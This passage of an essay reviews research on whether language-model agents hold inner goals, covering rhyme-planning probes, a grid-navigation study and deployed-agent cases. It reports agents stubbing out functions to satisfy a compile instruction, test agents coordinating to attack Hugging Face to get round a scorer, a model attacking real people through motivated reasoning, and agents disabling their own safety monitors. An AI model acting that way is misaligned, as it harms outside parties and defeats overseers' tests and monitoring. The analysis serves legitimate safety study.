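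In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) looked for the same mechanism in three families of open models. In the largest model of each family, probes could read the coming rhyme at the line break, although the rhyming word was on average eight tokens away. On ordinary text, probes predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequency. So the models represented something about the rhyme in advance.

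Patching showed whether the models used this information. In one test, a model had to continue "She felt a sudden sense of fright", and the researchers replaced some of its activity with activity from the same line ending in "fear". If the patch worked, the second line rhymed with "fear" instead, as in "and hoped that someone would appear". The table shows how often this happened when the researchers patched every layer at one position.

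| Model | Patch at the last word of the first line | Patch at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3 70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B relied on information at the line break. The other models went back to the rhyme word in the text whenever they needed it, although a probe could read the rhyme at the line break in some of them. In Gemma-3-27B, the patch at the last word stopped working around layer 30 of 62, just as the patch at the line break began to work. Ma and Rui traced most of this shift to five attention heads, the parts of an attention layer that fetch information from earlier positions. Patches with an all-zero vector or activity from a sentence about the weather didn't produce the new rhyme. However, Ma and Rui tested only five pairs of prompts, and the success rate for Gemma-3-27B varied widely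 between pairs.

Other studies find planning in more models, partly because they count more things as planning. Maar and colleagues' *What's the plan?* (2026) reports some planning even in the smallest models, and more in larger models and those further trained to follow instructions. Steering at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in every model, but steering at the line break worked only in some, including Gemma2 9B. In Hanna and Ameisen's *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), steering rhyme features in Qwen-3 models of 8 to 14 billion weights changed the rhyme. When Hanna and Ameisen then stopped steering and gave the models the steered line without its last word, the models returned to the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time. The words already written were evidently not enough to maintain the new rhyme, and the models could still get the original one from the first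 line.

The most recent test, *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026), found no usable plan at the line break in small open models. Across 8,640 generated lines, no intervention at the line break changed the rhyme, but the same interventions changed it when the model wrote the rhyming word. The paper suggests that planning at the line break may require a larger model, but allows that the plan may take a form its method can't detect. Size can't be the whole explanation, since Gemma2 9B used the line break in one study and the much larger Llama-3 70B did not in another.

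The best evidence for a plan comes from the rhyming experiments, where the plan covers a single line of verse. The plan is complete once the model has written "rabbit", and the next couplet uses another rhyme. An agent that repairs software may have to keep the same goal for hundreds of actions, and the rhyming experiments don't show that any internal state lasts that long.

### An agent on a grid

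*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, the study with the useless key, looked for a target inside an agent as well as in its behaviour. Raghu Arghal and eight colleagues used GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. At each step, the model received the whole grid as text, reasoned about it and chose one move. The grids were between 7 and 15 squares a side and ranged from having no inner walls to being complete mazes. The agent made ten attempts at each of 300 grids.

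The share of the agent's moves that lay on a shortest route was lower on larger grids. It was also lower in the mazes (67%) than on open grids (100%). Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the target, made no significant difference, so the agent wasn't relying on a habit such as heading right. On the grids where the key was useless because the door had been removed, 75% of the agent's wrong moves were towards the key.

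The researchers then trained probes on the model's activity at three tokens just before its reasoning and three just after. One probe took the coordinates of a square and predicted whether the square was open or contained a wall, the agent or the target. Another predicted the next ten moves all at once, so that it couldn't build a route from its own earlier predictions.

| What the probe read | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
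|---|---|---|
| What each square contained | 75% correct | 60% correct |
| Distance to the target | Wrong by 3.2 steps on average | Wrong by 2.7 steps on average |
| The next move | 41.5% correct | 66.5% correct |
| The next five moves | 7.3% entirely correct | Less often correct |

The probe usually labelled the target's square correctly, but it also labelled squares around it as the target, so the map was blurred. Its best single guess for the target's location was on average less than two squares off, even on the largest grids. On 11-by-11 grids, a linear probe got only 39% of squares right, while a more flexible probe got 76%, so the network doesn't seem to store the map in a simple form.

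Reasoning appears to replace some information about the grid with information about the next move. But the model has usually written down its chosen move by the end of its reasoning, so part of this change may come from the probe detecting a decision already in the text.

The result for five moves is well above random guessing, which would be right about 0.1% of the time. But random guessing is a weak comparison, because routes often go straight. Suppose an agent repeats its previous move 70% of the time. Picking one direction at random and guessing it for all five moves would then be entirely right in 0.25 × 0.7⁴, or 6%, of cases. Comparing the result with guesses based on how routes usually run would be more informative. The researchers did check that larger probes weren't solving the grids themselves, since the largest did no better than a medium-sized one.

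They also asked whether the agent's mistakes made sense given its own picture of the grid. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the map the probe recovered. They take this as a sign that many failures came from a false picture of the grid rather than the lack of a goal. An agent that walks to the wrong square may therefore be pursuing its goal as well as it can.

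| Squares a side | Moves right on the real grid | Moves right on the recovered map | Mistakes that the recovered map would make right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 97% | 90% | 48% |
| 9 | 95% | 88% | 42% |
| 11 | 84% | 77% | 74% |
| 13 | 79% | 79% | 65% |
| 15 | 79% | 79% | 60% |

The recovered map predicted the agent's moves no better than the real grid did at any grid size, though it should have predicted them better if false beliefs guided the agent. Of the moves that were wrong on the recovered map, between 61% and 87% were right on the real grid. Some mistakes would also look right on almost any altered map, because one or two of the four possible moves usually lead towards a target wherever it is. The researchers attribute the poor fit to the blurring, and found that the maps fitted better when they allowed several possible positions for the agent and target. But allowing more positions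 also makes any move more likely to count as right.

Patching was the more direct test. The researchers moved the agent or the target to make a second grid on which none of the originally correct moves was still correct. They then copied activity from the model's run on one grid into its run on the other. The agent's move didn't change in any of 456 runs when they patched one layer at a time, but it did change when they patched all layers at once, either at the grid tokens or immediately before the answer. However, patching all layers at the grid tokens is much like showing the model a different grid, and doing so just before the answer is much like replacing the answer.

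The experiments therefore show that the network contains information about the target, but they don't identify a state that represents the target and guides the moves. The researchers suggest that such a state may be spread over many layers. Anyone could check for one in the table of stored moves or the search program by reading the code, but a network's code only describes how to multiply its weights.

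### Recognising goal-directedness in general

A probe for the target's position can only detect a goal that researchers have already thought of. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, tried to recognise goal-directedness whatever the goal. They started from the idea that some rewards require more foresight than others. An agent that gets a reward at every step can do well by looking one step ahead, but if only a few places in a large environment carry a reward, it has to plan a long way ahead to reach them.

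They generate one set of agents that do well with rewards everywhere and another set that do well with sparse rewards, then train a classifier to tell them apart. If the classifier gives a new agent a probability *P* of belonging to the sparse set, its goal-directedness is

*G* = *P* / (1 − *P*).

An agent with a probability of 0.8 scores 4, and one equally likely to belong to either set scores 1. Tests in small artificial environments compared agents built for some reward with agents that acted at random. The most useful clue was whether an agent took actions that left it where it was, which agents built for a reward did less often.

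Xu and Rivera tested language models by training copies of Llama-2-7B on worked answers to mathematics problems. One copy learned from every token of each answer and another from a single random token. The classifier read the models' internal activity and was then tested on models trained on a different collection of problems. It correctly ranked models trained on one token as sparser than those trained on ten, and models trained on ten as sparser than those trained on all. Xu and Rivera call these results preliminary.

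The classifier found a real difference, but it probably has nothing to do with goals. In an environment, a sparse reward encourages foresight because an agent's early actions determine whether it ever reaches the reward. Here both models were predicting tokens in fixed answers, so skipping most of the tokens didn't give a model any way to bring about the remaining one. The reason sparse rewards encourage foresight therefore doesn't apply.

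Rajcic and Søgaard object that such a classifier learns from examples already chosen as goal-directed, so it inherits the assumptions behind that choice. Without an independent standard, nobody can check whether it has learned the right property. They add that two systems may pursue the same goal by different internal means. In their experiment, a probe that read the raw weights of up to 1,000 small networks couldn't tell which of two tasks each had learned. This result is weaker evidence against probes of internal activity, because networks can do exactly the same thing with their weights arranged in a different order.

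They also argue that part of a goal may lie outside the agent. A mouse may be searching for cheese while representing only something yellow. Even a researcher who could read its brain perfectly would find only a representation of yellow, and would have to know which things around the mouse are yellow to predict where it will end up. A coding agent might similarly represent only a green tick on the screen. Whether this amounts to wanting a working program depends on what makes the tick appear.

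### From information to desire

The grid study takes up what David Chalmers (2025) calls propositional interpretability, a programme that aims to read attitudes such as beliefs and desires from a network. An attitude has a content, such as that the tests pass, and a way of holding it. Someone can believe that the tests pass, want them to pass, or doubt that they do. A probe that detects "the tests pass" in a coding agent's internal activity identifies the content, but doesn't show which attitude, if any, the agent has towards it.

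Researchers could help distinguish these possibilities by strengthening this state while the tests are still failing. If the state works as a belief, the agent should stop and report success. If it works as a desire, the agent should try harder to repair the program. If it only tracks what the user has been talking about, the agent might mention the tests more often but otherwise behave as before. The grid experiments did not make this distinction, since no change to a single layer affected what the agent did.

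None of these experiments demonstrates an inner goal that outlasts one task. The planned rhyme is the clearest inner goal of these, but the model needs it only until the end of the line. The target on the grid lasts longer, but the agent rereads it at every step. Xu and Rivera's classifier detects a lasting effect of training but doesn't identify any outcome that the model favours.

The grid study also included a version that required more memory, in which squares stayed hidden until the agent came close to them. GPT-OSS-20B retraced its steps needlessly and walked towards dead ends it had already seen. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a much stronger model, made the same two mistakes. Both models reasoned mostly about the next move and hardly mentioned earlier ones. The researchers suspect that the models had never trained on similar problems. An agent that firmly kept its goal but used its history badly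 could fail in the same ways. Because of these failures, the main experiments showed the agent the whole grid.

Research on personas has found internal states that do seem to last. The direction that separates the Assistant from other characters and the feature that controls wider misbehaviour in GPT-4o both come from the weights and can affect many unrelated conversations. But they represent a kind of speaker, not an outcome. A certain kind of speaker may favour certain outcomes, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did when it completed the coin flips in favour of the task it preferred. To show that an inner goal caused this behaviour, researchers would have to find a state that represents the preferred outcome, change it, and see the model's choices change in both the coin flips and unrelated tasks.

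## What deployed agents have done, and what it shows

The plans and targets researchers have found inside models last only for a line of verse or a walk across a grid, but whole systems built on language models have worked towards a single goal for days. Two cases from 2026 are unusually well documented. In one, agents did what an engineer wanted, and in the other they attacked an outside company.

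### Half a million lines in 11 days

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript, the main language of the web. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move its 535,496 lines of code from Zig to Rust, a programming language that rules out many of the memory errors that kept making Bun crash. He thought three engineers would need about a year to do this by hand. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he did it in 11 days with an early version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

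Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he isn't a neutral witness. Willison (2026), an outsider, checked part of Sumner's account by searching the copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on his own computer. He found the names of 563 Rust files, which suggests that Anthropic does ship the new version, but this doesn't show how much Sumner had to intervene.

He first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate Zig into Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. He then ran about 50 workflows, each repeating one kind of job, such as translating every file or repairing every failing test. Up to 64 copies of the model worked at once. Typically one copy wrote a change, two others looked for faults in it, and a fourth applied the corrections. Bun's existing tests, which make more than a million checks, worked equally well on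 the old and new versions.

The plan was spread over several parts of this system. The last column of the table is an inference from how the system worked, since Sumner didn't try removing the parts.

| Part of the system | What it held | What would probably happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Sumner | The aim of a faithful translation, and the decision to accept the result | Faults in the workflows would go uncorrected |
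| Written guides | How to translate each pattern | Agents would make conflicting choices |
| Workflows | The order of the work and each agent's role | Agents would stop after their first batch |
| Error lists and tests | What remained to be done | Nobody could tell when the work was finished |
| One run of the model | A batch of files or errors | Another run could take its place |

The false starts are the best evidence of what the agents were aiming at. At one stage, Sumner told them to get every part of the program to compile, meaning that the software that translates code for the machine would accept it. The agents started replacing functions that caused errors with empty stand-ins, which satisfied the wording of the instruction but defeated its purpose. They also wrote long comments to justify their workarounds, so Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any change that needed such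 a comment, and the problem was gone within hours. The agents did not hold the larger aim firmly enough to correct a badly worded instruction, and Sumner noticed the mismatch because he still had that aim in mind.

The model still contributed substantially. After translating the files, the agents faced about 16,000 compiler errors. The guides couldn't cover each one, so the agents had to work out the fixes themselves. Later, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23 in two days. The model pursued each target over a short stretch of work, while the documents, the tests and Sumner kept the targets directed at the same overall goal. No single run had to sustain a year's worth of work, so the case doesn't show a year-long time horizon in METR's sense.

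The whole system, like the firm with a strategy document, can have a goal that the model alone lacks. But for most of the 11 days, that system included an engineer who read the output and repaired the process. Running the same workflows without him would better test how far the agents could persist unaided.

Sumner explains the separate reviewers by saying that "The Claude that wrote the code wants the code to get accepted", while the reviewing Claude wants to find faults. If "wants" is right here, the same network wanted opposite things under two prompts, as Christiano's objection would lead us to expect. The system also achieved only what its tests measured. Every test passed before Sumner accepted the translation, but 19 faults it had introduced came to light later, and his team has since fixed them.

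### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that require an agent to use one specified weakness in a program to obtain a secret string. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a place where they could leave messages for one another, and about 700 of these then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Around 95% ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to the public. Although this was a test rather than ordinary deployment, Hugging Face and its data were real.

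Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, tried to establish why the agents did it. Two of them work for METR and one for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. They spent six days at OpenAI examining about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' private reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from the message board.

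They concluded that the agents seemed to want to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked more than to steal answers. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of its tasks are impossible by the permitted route, and many of the agents had such tasks. The agents had already worked out the secret strings another way, but they believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for using the wrong method. They hoped that files on Hugging Face would show them how to get round this.

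Part of the evidence comes from an AI analyst that read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour and labelled their apparent reasons for joining. It could label more than one reason for each agent.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared resources or login details | 66 |
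| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to exploit | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the analyst had to choose one main reason for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% of the agents and solutions or records for about 30%.

The agents' actions fit this account. They already had the strings, so more answers would have gained them little. One leading agent hoped that Hugging Face's computers might be connected to the programs in the test, and seemed to lose interest in the attack when others found no connection. Bratman would expect a planner to drop a means once it no longer serves the end. The agents were also wrong about OpenAI's scorer. It didn't read transcripts, so they could have got full marks just by submitting the strings. It is hard to explain why they worked for days instead without mentioning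 both their goal and their false belief about the scorer.

The agents' written reasoning is more useful here than a chatbot's answer about its goals, because they wrote openly about cheating and so were less likely to be composing their reasons for a human reader. But the investigators had little chance to check the analyst's reading of this material. The analyst was GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. It tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it read about, and Wijk and colleagues couldn't rule out that it had misled them. They say they didn't carefully inspect the labels in the table. They also found that about 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had falsified, though only as small, obvious experiments. The general account of the motive seems sound, but the percentages are rough.

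More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the main phase of the attack joined in, but these weren't hundreds of separate decisions, because the agents were reading one another's messages and may have treated some of them as instructions. The investigators studied only agents that had used the board, so their figures don't show how an agent that never found one would behave. Summerfield and colleagues' warning about striking anecdotes still applies to this case, even though it had 700 participants.

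As with Bun, much of the plan was stored in text. The agent that started the board was running short of its budget, so it passed its notes to another agent with the same task. That agent then directed hundreds of others. The project could therefore outlast any one agent. Unlike with Bun, no engineer had written the plan or was correcting it.

### Four readings

People who accept all these facts can still disagree about what the agents' conduct says about their goals.

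| Reading | How it explains the attack | What should happen if conditions change |
|---|---|---|
| A goal of the model's own | The model favours passing scores, or the success of other agents, whatever its task | It works towards the same end in unrelated tasks, even against the user's wishes |
| An assigned task pursued too far | The agents wanted to pass OpenAI's test and disregarded its limits | They stop if the operator cancels the test or makes an honest pass possible |
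| A habit rewarded in training | Agents that found ways round a scorer did well in earlier training | It appears in tasks that resemble the training, even where it gains nothing, and weakens after retraining without those rewards |
| A character played out | The messages had come to read like a story about a band of hackers | It changes with the style of the messages, even if the facts stay the same |

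One of the investigators gave a personal view of the attack in a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, and a commenter there suggested that the agents were just trying very hard to complete the task. The same could be true of other systems. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that OpenAI shelved the model because it didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope, although it had become less likely to leave hard tasks unfinished.

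Under this reading, we have to specify which task the agents were pursuing. Their instructions named the one weakness they could use and warned that any other method would fail, so they were trying to pass rather than to do the task as OpenAI had written it. Some agents didn't even try to pass themselves, and volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own attempt but give the others information. One of them still had a very large budget and hesitated to give up its chance, but agreed after others pressed it, reasoning that its prospects were perhaps "already near zero". Another agent deleted its experiment because the risk to its own task was too great.

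Training could explain both the cheating and the cooperation. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that agents had learned to collaborate in certain cases, and OpenAI has said that agents were already using unauthorised message boards during training in May. If those agents scored well, training would have reinforced what they did. The investigation didn't cover training, so it can't show whether this happened.

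IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*, from October 2026, describes a benchmark that measures how often models take forbidden or dishonest shortcuts. Claude Opus 5.5 had a cheating rate of 11%, and Grok had a rate of 78%. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on the benchmark and on *Utility Engineering*, says that a plain instruction such as "Do your own work" can sometimes manage the problem. An ingrained goal of passing at any cost should be harder to remove than that. But the agents in the ExploitGym test ignored clear instructions.

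The agents tried several approaches, divided up the work and dropped ideas that failed. If this was a habit, it was a very general one, something like "look for any way to get a pass", and a habit that general is hard to distinguish from a goal. Both readings could also be true, because the goal may have come from training.

The agents' talk of a "collective" and of "sacrifice" fits the role-play reading, as does their excitement about the message board. Their text resembled fiction, but this doesn't show that the resemblance caused the attack. On the published evidence, a trained tendency to seek a passing result, combined with impossible tasks and encouragement from other agents, explains most of what happened. The transcripts can be explained without an aim that would persist in unrelated work, but they don't rule one out.

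### Changing one thing at a time

An uncontrolled incident seldom shows which of these readings is right, because they all fit what happened and differ over what would have happened under other conditions. In July, the agents had impossible tasks, large budgets, internet access and hundreds of other agents to work with, all at once. Nobody can now rerun the main model without one of these conditions, because OpenAI said the model was no longer available even to its own researchers.

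Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* reports that agents in a UK AI Security Institute evaluation took unauthorised actions online in August 2026. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people outside the test. According to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, the Institute later gave the model a standard summary of what it had done, then either let it continue or asked whether continuing would be harmful. The researchers also edited the summary to say that the target was a real person with no connection to the evaluation.

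The edits didn't reduce the rate of attacks. The model would agree that an attack was harmful and then carry it out, or would wrongly conclude that the target was simulated. Its mistakes on this point always favoured continuing. The Institute calls this "motivated reasoning" and found more of it in Mythos 5 than in less capable Anthropic models.

These results count against the idea that the model attacked only because it had innocently mistaken real people for simulated ones. They don't show why it attacked, since a goal of its own, excessive devotion to the task or a trained habit could each bias its reasoning in this way. The summary may also have influenced the model more simply, by describing an attack already under way. The fund-manager experiments found that a record of earlier actions can lead a model to repeat them. The researchers could test for this with a summary in which the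 model has not yet done anything wrong. They could also tell the model that the task is over, which should stop an agent whose only goal is to complete it.

OpenAI faces a similar choice between explanations. In October 2026, TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* reported that the company didn't know whether two of its coding agents had followed instructions overzealously or tended to evade monitoring. It would help to tell 100 agents not to send messages while they worked, where the only automatic message was a safety alert for 50 of them and a routine progress report for the rest. If 12 agents switched off the alert and 11 switched off the report, they would probably just be reading the instruction too broadly. If 12 switched off the alert but only one switched off the report, it would look much more like they were avoiding oversight.

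Even the second result wouldn't show whether the agents had a goal of avoiding oversight or a narrower habit learned in training. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to ask whether they can trace misbehaviour to particular training runs, and accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months. If investigators found such runs, the developer could train another copy of the model without them and see whether the behaviour disappeared, both in the original task and in tasks that looked nothing like it.
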